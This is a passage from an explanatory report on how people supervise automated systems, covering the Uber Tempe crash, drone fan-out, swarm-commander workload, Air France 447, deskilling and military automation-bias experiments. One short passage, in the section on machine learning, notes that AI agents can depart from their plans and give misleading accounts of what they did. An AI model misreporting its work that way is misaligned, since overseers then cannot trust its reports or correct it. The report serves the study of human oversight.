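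Watching television at the wheel also broke company rules that the operator had learned in training. Other operators broke the rules too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had violated its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. There may have been more violations, because managers seldom checked the in-car videos, and usually only after someone reported a problem.

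The NTSB also cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, which fits Endsley's automation conundrum. The 1993 experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, so it supports a slightly different point, that supervisors can also become less watchful with a mediocre system if its reliability is constant.

Uber had relied increasingly on the operator as it removed other protections. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. It had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with these systems on, using 20 variations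 in how the woman walked. Emergency braking alone avoided the collision in 17 simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight of operators and measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

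### How many machines can one person handle?

The Tempe operator had one car and very little to do. Much research on drones and robots concerns the opposite case, in which one person looks after as many machines as possible. The usual starting point is *fan-out*, an estimate of how many machines that person can handle. It uses two quantities:

- *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably without help.
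- *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the person needs to get it working acceptably again.

Each machine goes through a cycle of NT + IT seconds, of which it occupies the person for IT seconds. The number of such turns that fit into one cycle is

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly by itself for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, fan-out is 90/15 + 1 = 7. The operator helps each of the seven drones in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

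This assumes that help begins the moment a drone needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that a model should include the time drones spend waiting, since long waits could lead to a system failure. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in course slides on the paper, list three kinds of waiting. A drone waits while the operator understands and solves its problem, which the simple formula already counts as interaction time. It may also wait in a queue while the operator helps other drones. Finally, it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help, which is a loss of situation awareness. If WT stands for the second and third kinds, the formula becomes

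FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting per interaction, fan-out is 90/30 + 1 = 4. Each drone now spends 30 of every 120 seconds waiting for help or getting it. With four drones, on average one is waiting or being helped at any moment. A fifth drone would raise that average above one.

In a simulation with several independent drones of the same type, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%. The main source of delay was loss of situation awareness. They also examined "management by exception", in which the automation acts unless the operator objects, as at level 6 on the ten-level scale. This should shorten queues and interactions, but the time operators took to notice problems still lowered predicted capacity by 36%. A fan-out of seven would fall to about two with the 67% cut and about four with the 36% cut. More automation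 therefore reduces the operator's work, but the operator still has to notice when a drone needs help.

Even the extended formula uses averages, and drones do not take turns neatly. A standard queueing model shows what happens if the times vary at random around the same averages of 90 and 15 seconds:

| Drones | Share of time the operator is free | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 8 seconds |
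| 7 | 19% | 24 seconds |
| 10 | 4% | 52 seconds |

With seven drones, the operator has nothing to do for almost a fifth of the time, yet a drone that needs help waits 24 seconds on average. This happens because sometimes no drone needs help and sometimes three do at once, and the operator can't use idle time to handle later requests. The table also shows that waiting time rises with the number of drones, so a planner can't assume that the wait measured with four will be the same with seven.

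The model still treats each drone's trouble as unrelated to the others'. Jamming, bad weather or a software fault can affect them all together. If all seven drones need help at the same moment, the operator reaches the last one after 90 seconds. If a drone can safely wait only 30 seconds, the operator can start helping just three in time, at 0, 15 and 30 seconds. In such an emergency the limit is

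1 + (longest safe wait) / IT

and neglect time does not appear in it at all. Drones that can fly alone for an hour produce a large fan-out, but their operator is no better able to deal with a failure that hits every drone together.

### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried much larger groups in its OFFSET programme, in which teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots through mock towns at army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of one team's two swarm commanders at the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021 (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023).

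Each commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander usually loaded a mission plan and then chose tactics, such as surveying a building, rather than steering robots. Software picked suitable robots nearby, which planned their own routes. Oregon State University, where Adams works, compares this to a quarterback selecting a play and making small adjustments. At one point a commander prepared a single tactic for close to 60 vehicles, whereas fan-out assumes a separate interaction for each machine. The number of groups and the number of robots in trouble then limit the commander more than the size of the swarm does.

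The commanders wore sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Software used these readings and the noise level in the room to estimate overall workload every five seconds, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, were in the overload range, and none were in the underload range. Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title.

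Some periods were more difficult than the average suggests. On the day official visitors came, the team tried to launch all 91 of its physical robots at once and keep as many as possible moving. Robots blocked one another's paths, and the commander stepped in to free them earlier than usual. During the 35 minutes the visitors were watching, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5% in the rest of the shift. The longest unbroken overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds and came after the visitors had left, when the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. Like the delays in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, this overload came from trying to find out what the machines were doing.

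The next day, the wireless network kept breaking down for the first hour and a half, and each network restart required restarting every vehicle in the swarm.

Several things make the yes less general than it sounds:

- Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week.
- Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems in the field and ran the software that passed on commands.
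- On the main measurement days the team had between 81 and 93 physical robots ready, so it passed 100 only by adding simulated ones.
- The headset left no room for an eye tracker. The researchers filled in visual workload with average values from a model of a different task, although one commander thought that vision contributed most to the load.

The study measured how busy the commanders were but did not test whether they caught mistakes, which is its biggest gap for anyone interested in weapons. The robots identified people and hazards by reading printed markers that DARPA had placed around the town, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a soldier or a civilian. A commander can send 60 drones to look at buildings with a single command but can't check 60 proposed targets that quickly, so the exercise supports using large swarms for searching much more than for attacking.

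### Alerts, rotation and adaptive automation

An alarm can make up for inattention only if it leaves the operator time to act. In the Tempe crash, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact because the software had been slow to recognise the danger. According to Volvo's simulation, its system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact if it had been on. A full stop at maximum braking took about 2.1 seconds, which would have left her 0.4 seconds to look up, understand and brake. Slowing down without stopping might still have let the pedestrian get across. But the changes that prevented the crash in simulation, Volvo's automatic braking and Uber's later software, did not depend on the operator.

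False alarms make alerts less useful. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes network security analysts who must investigate large numbers of mostly false alerts one by one. People who approve a software agent's requests all day may tire in a similar way. Making alarms less sensitive reduces interruptions, but some real dangers then trigger no alarm. Uber faced this trade-off when it suppressed hard braking.

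After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime and notify a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat has looked away from the road for several seconds. Unlike a collision warning, the chime doesn't depend on the software detecting a hazard. If it had sounded three seconds into the operator's last glance away, she would have had about one second to see the woman and begin maximum braking. It would probably have helped more earlier, since seven of her glances away in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds. But a gaze alarm can't detect whether someone looking at the road is paying attention to it.

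Laboratory research gives good support for breaks and rotation. In one of the early experiments that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the loss of detections and the slowing of responses. Working schedules rarely allow such frequent breaks. Before the crash, Uber required a break after at most 4.5 hours of driving, and afterwards it reduced this to two hours. The operator had been driving for about 45 minutes when the crash happened, so neither rule would have required a break by then. A moving car or an armed drone still needs a supervisor during the break, which means paying for a second person, who needs time to catch up on what is happening.

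Uber brought back the second person, who now handles the tablet and also watches the road. In the last OFFSET shift, two commanders shared the largest swarm of the exercise, 140 physical and 60 simulated robots, and none of the 1,046 workload estimates reached overload. One shift is weak evidence, especially as the team used only half the town that day. Two supervisors may also each leave the checking to the other, a risk that Gaube and colleagues identified in hiring.

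*Adaptive automation* changes how much the machine does as conditions change. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe it as a possible way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. Adams and colleagues report an earlier test in which people supervised a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, with its tasks spread over several screens. Software estimated their workload during the test and chose a level of autonomy to match, and their overall performance improved.

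That result does not show that people caught more of the automation's mistakes. A system that takes over more work whenever its supervisor is overloaded will do the most on its own when the supervisor is least able to check it. It may also misjudge the supervisor's workload. On the visitors' day, stress appears to have raised the commander's heart and breathing rates, and the software estimated a high physical workload although the commander was barely moving. An adaptive system relying on that estimate could have taken tasks away from a commander who was nervous but coping.

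A supervisor with too little to do needs the opposite adjustment. The car in Tempe could have handed back some of the driving from time to time, which would have given the operator a reason to look at the road and kept her driving skills in use. But a handover would have been risky if she was looking at her phone when it began, so the car would have had to make sure she was paying attention first.

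## Knowledge: understanding the situation and the machine

A supervisor can be alert, look at the right part of the screen and still approve a mistake, because noticing something is different from knowing what it means. An officer whose software has labelled a civilian bus as a military truck needs three kinds of knowledge. Knowledge of the *situation* includes what else is on the road. Knowledge of the *machine* includes the software's tendency to confuse long vehicles seen from above. Knowledge of the *task* means being able to tell vehicles apart in aerial images and to judge what the rules allow.

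The National Academies committee cites a NATO working group, which holds that people have meaningful control only if they understand the situation well enough and can predict what the system will do. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* adds a third kind of knowledge, skill, for drivers, who have to keep practising so that they can take over when the automation fails. The three kinds of knowledge go out of date at different speeds, since a picture of the situation can be wrong within seconds, while a skill may take months to fade.

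### Three levels of situation awareness

Endsley's 1995 model divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, illustrate them with a fighter pilot:

- At level 1, the pilot sees several aircraft and recognises them as enemy fighters in a particular arrangement.
- At level 2, the pilot identifies the arrangement as a known formation and understands what it suggests about the enemy's aims.
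- At level 3, the pilot works out how aircraft in that formation are likely to attack, given the pilot's own position and heading, and can start an evasive manoeuvre in time.

A novice may see the same aircraft and get no further than level 1. Software can now do some of this work, for example by marking the aircraft as a threat and predicting an attack from the left. The pilot then has a projection without having done the reasoning behind it, which makes it harder to notice if the projection is wrong.

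Experienced pilots get from level 1 to level 3 quickly by using mental models, their working pictures of how aircraft and enemies behave. A mental model also fills gaps with typical values, which lets a pilot act on incomplete information but can mislead him when a case only looks typical. Endsley and Jones report that most of the pilots who died or went missing in the air war over Vietnam did so in their first ten missions, and that the US Air Force created exercises such as Red Flag to give crews that early experience more safely. This pattern doesn't prove that mental models kept the experienced pilots alive, since those who survived ten missions may have been better from the start.

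People also need a mental model of the machine. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example of a crew losing track of which mode their automation was in. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The *out-of-the-loop performance problem* is the trouble people have taking over when automation fails. They have lost track of what is going on, and perhaps some of their skill. The name is confusing because they still have the authority to intervene.

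Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the problem with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They compared five arrangements, in which people decided alone, decided with the program's advice, approved its decisions, could veto its decisions, or left everything to it. The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided. Decisions after the failure were slower when situation awareness was low, and the amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people who receive a decision do less with the information behind it. The experiment was too short for anyone's skills to fade, so a person can be slow to take over even when fully trained.

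Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance*, had 30 people work with automation that took over different parts of a simulated task. Automating the execution of actions improved performance most while the automation worked, but people who had stopped carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well when it failed. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and improved situation awareness, though performance rose only slightly. These results give some reason to doubt the common advice to automate the actions and leave the decisions to a person.

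A weapons experiment gives some support for keeping the last step manual. The pilots in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) had to track, monitor and find targets. In one condition the computer located and identified each target and released the weapon, and in another it did everything except the release. Pilots who kept control of the release responded faster in the separate monitoring task, which suggests that the final decision kept them more engaged. The result does not show whether they would have refused to fire at a wrongly identified target.

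### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the best-known account of why automation makes its supervisor's job harder. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate. The operator keeps the leftovers, and has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
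2. Physical skills fade without use. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while an unpractised one overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target.
3. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which a person who only watches rarely does.
4. Watching does not provide the up-to-date picture that comes from being in control. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.
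5. The operator has to take over when something is already wrong, and so needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

Automation therefore takes away the practice that operators need for when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. She also warned that later generations of supervisors would lack the skills that the first supervisors of an automated plant had gained by running it manually.

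Bainbridge's paper also discusses the irony, which Sterz and colleagues noted about AI, that people have to correct a system meant to outperform them. She called this an impossible task. That is too strong as a general rule, since people can often recognise a wrong answer even when they could not have produced a better one. An officer may know from a phone call that a vehicle the software labelled a truck is a bus, however good the software is at reading images. Bainbridge's point holds best when the supervisor has only the computer's data and less time to study it.

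### How much skill do people lose?

The second and third premises make testable predictions. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed parts of the automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. So the skills that faded most were the ones a supervisor needs in order to notice that something is wrong. These pilots had all learned to fly by hand, so the study doesn't answer Bainbridge's question about the generation after them.

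*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres before and after they introduced software that highlights possible growths, comparing only colonoscopies done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The two groups contained different patients, and the comparison covered only three months on each side. The doctors may have lost skill, or they may have got used to waiting for highlights, which were absent in these examinations.

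*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI affects learning a skill rather than forgetting one. In the experiment, 52 software developers completed tasks with a programming library they did not know, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the biggest gap on questions about finding faults in code. Because the assistant was assigned at random, this is stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy figures, though it covers a single session.

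Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. This may only mean that the writing took less effort, so it is weak evidence of how well those people could later judge an essay. The worry that people will never learn the task properly because they had AI from the start is better supported.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air safety investigator, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and 4 minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

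The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up hard. The BEA attributes the first pull to shock, but could only suggest why he kept the nose up. Within a minute the aircraft had climbed until it was too slow for its height and stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew needed to push the nose down to recover.

Both co-pilots partly understood the situation. Within about ten seconds they had noticed a problem with the airspeed display, but they did not connect it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Neither mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast.

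The machine made that mistake easier. The crew received no message that the airspeed readings were unreliable, and one message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The failure had also switched the flight controls to a mode without the normal protection against stalling. The other co-pilot read out this change, but the pilot flying may not have understood it, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. Meanwhile the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the display, reappeared and indicated that he should raise the nose.

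The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. The stall procedure for take-off includes a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees, and the BEA suggests that the pilot flying may have remembered this number and used it in the wrong phase of flight. If so, the pilot filled a gap in their mental model with a value from another situation.

The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He had less than three minutes to work out what was happening, whereas Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves at least a quarter of an hour to do this. He did not identify the stall either.

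The crash fits Bainbridge's fifth premise very well. It fits her second less well, because that premise is about losing a skill and these pilots had never acquired it. The BEA found that airline crews did no manual flying at high altitude and that training did not make up for this. It also found that almost all the crews who had heard a stall warning in similar incidents considered it surprising and irrelevant, so these pilots were not alone in misunderstanding it.

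French courts have disagreed about who was to blame for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Air France and Airbus blamed pilot error. In 2023 a court acquitted them because it found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter over 2009 crash* (2026).

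### What machine learning adds

Engineers wrote the rules that the A330's autopilot followed, so they could in principle describe its modes in a manual. Machine learning removes much of that advantage. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance everything an AI agent might do or every way it might fail, because developers build agents to work out their own steps. An agent can also give a misleading account of what it did, so a supervisor can't rely on asking it to correct their mental model of it.

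People then rely on rough rules. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both rules save time and are often right, but a developer who follows them will miss cases where the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault.

Updates cause a different problem, because they can suddenly make a good mental model wrong. Suppose that targeting software mislabels 40 vehicles in 1,000, all of them buses. An officer who has learned this rechecks anything that might be a bus, catching 36 of the errors and missing four. A new version mislabels only 20 vehicles in 1,000, all of them tractors with trailers. The officer still rechecks buses, catches two errors by luck and misses 18, more than four times as many as before, even though the software makes half as many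 errors.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) had participants learn when to trust a program's recommendations. They found that an update that made the program more accurate could still make the human and program together do worse if it introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust it. Telling supervisors that the new version is "better" could add to the problem. Supervisors need to know which errors the update fixed and which it introduced, and the developers may not know that themselves.

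### Training and practice

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. An officer who reviews targets could similarly identify some vehicles before seeing the software's labels, which would also give commanders a regular measure of the officer's skill. Manual practice is harder to arrange when the machine does something no person can do, such as tracking dozens of missiles at once.

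Simulators are the usual alternative, but trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation. Air France's crews had practised losing their airspeed readings, but in a predetermined scenario without the many messages that appeared on Flight 447. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to training and procedures, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

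Less predictable training seems to help pilots handle surprises. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) had two groups of ten pilots practise a control problem in a simulator, one in varied, unpredictable scenarios and the other in a predictable series. When a new problem then surprised both groups, the first handled it better. The groups were small, and because the test came soon after the training, the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

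People can also learn where a particular system fails, if its failures follow a simple pattern. In a second 2019 paper, on mental models in human-AI teams, Bansal and colleagues had people work with a program whose errors followed rules the researchers had set. Participants did worse when the pattern involved more features, or when the program failed only some of the times those features appeared. An officer can use a simple rule such as "it confuses buses with trucks at dusk". But modern AI systems often fail in less regular ways, and a list of past failures may encourage people to trust everything that isn't on it.

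Some failures develop within a few seconds, which leaves the operator no time to use any of this knowledge. For these, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

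## Trust: relying on the machine too much or too little

An officer reviewing targets can't recheck everything the software proposes and rarely knows enough about the software to predict all its mistakes, so whether the officer accepts a proposal depends partly on trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a standard account, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust guides people most when complexity or unexpected events keep them from fully understanding the system.

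### What trust rests on

Lee and See name three bases for trusting a system:

- *Performance* is what the system does and how well it has done it so far. An officer who has seen the software label 200 vehicles correctly has evidence of this kind.
- *Process* is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. Software that recognises vehicles by their outlines deserves less trust when camouflage nets cover them, however good its record is.
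- *Purpose* is what the designers built the system for. Software for counting lorries at a border crossing may do that very well and still be a poor way to choose targets.

A new system has no track record, so its first users have to judge it by how it works and what it was designed to do, which usually means believing what the developers tell them.

Trust is an attitude, whereas *reliance* is a behaviour, and a person can have one without the other. An officer who distrusts the software may approve its proposals anyway because there is no time to check them. Another may trust the software but overrule it because the video seems clear. Researchers therefore measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording people's decisions. Reliance can also be partial. An officer might accept the software's label "truck" but ask for a second image before approving a strike.

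Reliance also affects trust. People who stop using a system no longer find out how often it is right, so unjustified distrust can last a long time.

### When following the machine is right

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand. Lee and See call it *misuse* when people rely on automation inappropriately and *disuse* when they reject its capabilities.

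Suppose software labels 1,000 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 950 right. It labels 900 in daylight, with 18 errors, and 100 at dusk, with 32 errors. An officer working alone would be right 85% of the time in either light. The officer would make 50 errors by always following the software, about 150 by always ignoring it, and about 33 by following it in daylight and ignoring it at dusk (18 in daylight and 15 at dusk). The software is 95% reliable overall but only 68% reliable at dusk, so an officer who relies on the overall figure at dusk trusts it too much. Lee and See use *specificity* to mean how closely trust follows differences in reliability between situations or between parts of a system.

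The same reasoning applies to a single disagreement. If the software is right with probability q and the officer with probability p, there are only two possible answers, and their errors are independent, then the chance that the software is right when they disagree is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

In the example this is about 90% by day and 27% at dusk. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the officer should defer to the machine whenever q is greater than p. The right amount of reliance therefore depends on the person's skill as well as the machine's. This matters for the experiments below because most of them count how often people change their answers.

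### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong output, as when an officer approves a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a truck. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when an officer overlooks a school beside the target because the software did not flag it.

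*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's output even though it is at least as reliable as the alternative. It can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who rejected correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The same officer can accept bad advice and reject good advice at different times. In signal detection theory, this officer has low sensitivity, meaning difficulty telling good advice from bad. A general warning to be more sceptical would lead the officer to accept less bad advice but also reject more good advice. A warning helps more when an officer can tell the two apart but accepts advice too readily.

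### Deferring to a robot that guesses

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of overtrust from two experiments, one with 135 students and one with 423 adults online. Participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. After a robot gave its assessment, the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

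The researchers tried to make the choice feel serious by showing participants pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike causes, and by telling them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. The participants did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
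| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants would have done much better if they had ignored the robot. In the rounds where it disagreed with them, the online group's final answers were less accurate than random guessing.

The participants had little chance to calibrate their trust. The robot said that it could make mistakes but also that it could process this kind of image, and participants never learned during the experiment whether any answer was right. In Lee and See's terms, they had no evidence of the robot's performance and a false description of its process. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. People who believe the robot is better at the task have good reason to defer to it when they disagree, so their main mistake was overrating the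 robot.

Many students changed their answer without being convinced that the new one was right. Those who changed had rated their confidence in their original answer at 49 out of 100, and rated their confidence in the new one at 48. Those who kept their original answer had rated their confidence in it at 66. Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. A physical robot and one projected on a screen influenced the students equally. Online, people changed 68% of the answers that a talking humanoid contradicted, and 65% of those contradicted by a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text.

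### Preferring a human source

Experiments on Israeli military personnel, by contrast, found reluctance to rely on the machine. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested its effect on combat decisions in two experiments with 2,015 participants. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially in scenarios with high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

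*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

They also tested "explainable AI" features, which give the user more of the information behind a recommendation. According to the abstract, these reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky says that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the two sources. This may be because people assume a human officer has reasons for a recommendation even when the officer does not state them, but do not assume the same of software. An explanation would then supply the missing evidence of how the software reached its recommendation.

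Closing the gap is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify the extra trust. If it often mistakes civilians for fighters, an explanation that makes officers more willing to approve its proposals will lead to more wrongful deaths.

The comparison shows which source people prefer, but not whether they trust either one by the right amount. Participants could have approved too many strikes from both sources while approving fewer from the software. Still, the comparison has by far the largest military sample discussed here, and it is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. In a smaller experiment, described in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also found no such deference. On-screen AI labels made no detectable difference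 to when 81 Australian cadets chose to shoot.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most test rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

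People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so people changed their answers in roughly 46% of the rounds where the advice contradicted them, fairly close to the 58% for Holbrook's students.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. In their view, people with no background are averse to AI, those with a little rely on it too much, and those with a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

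The rise and fall alone can't establish this, because people with the most background changed their answers even less often than those with the least, and so could equally be the most averse. Better evidence is that, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background increased.

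In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder ones a hidden feature could make the advice impossible to check.

| | Cadets | Public |
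|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful measure of automation bias, because this bias can appear only in rounds where the advice is wrong. It adjusts for differences in practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

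The last row probably isn't evidence of massive algorithm aversion, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 1,580 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 on which the percentages are based, so the count seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

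The published counts allow a rough estimate of whether the advice helped. If half of the rounds came with correct advice, members of the public corrected a wrong answer about 78 times and abandoned a right one 143 times, so the advice made them less accurate overall. The cadets corrected about 29 wrong answers and abandoned about 20 right ones, so they about broke even or gained slightly.

The cadets also changed more of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether it was a human or an AI made little difference. The public changed about as many answers under either description of testing (11.7% and 11.4%). The description did not indicate the adviser's accuracy in this experiment, though test results usually do in real life.

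On a questionnaire about trust in AI, scored from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. People's scores did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice, so such a questionnaire would do little to help a commander find the officers most likely to approve a bad target.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' results, though they say they can't prove it, and other explanations are possible. The public group's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it. The cadets were also in the American military, whereas the public group came from nine countries, and the cadets took part three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. Only 45% of the cadets invited took part. In Defense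 One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, Horowitz says the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". To isolate the effect of a course, researchers could randomly choose which cadets take it first and test everyone before the rest take it.

### Fast advice and slow advice

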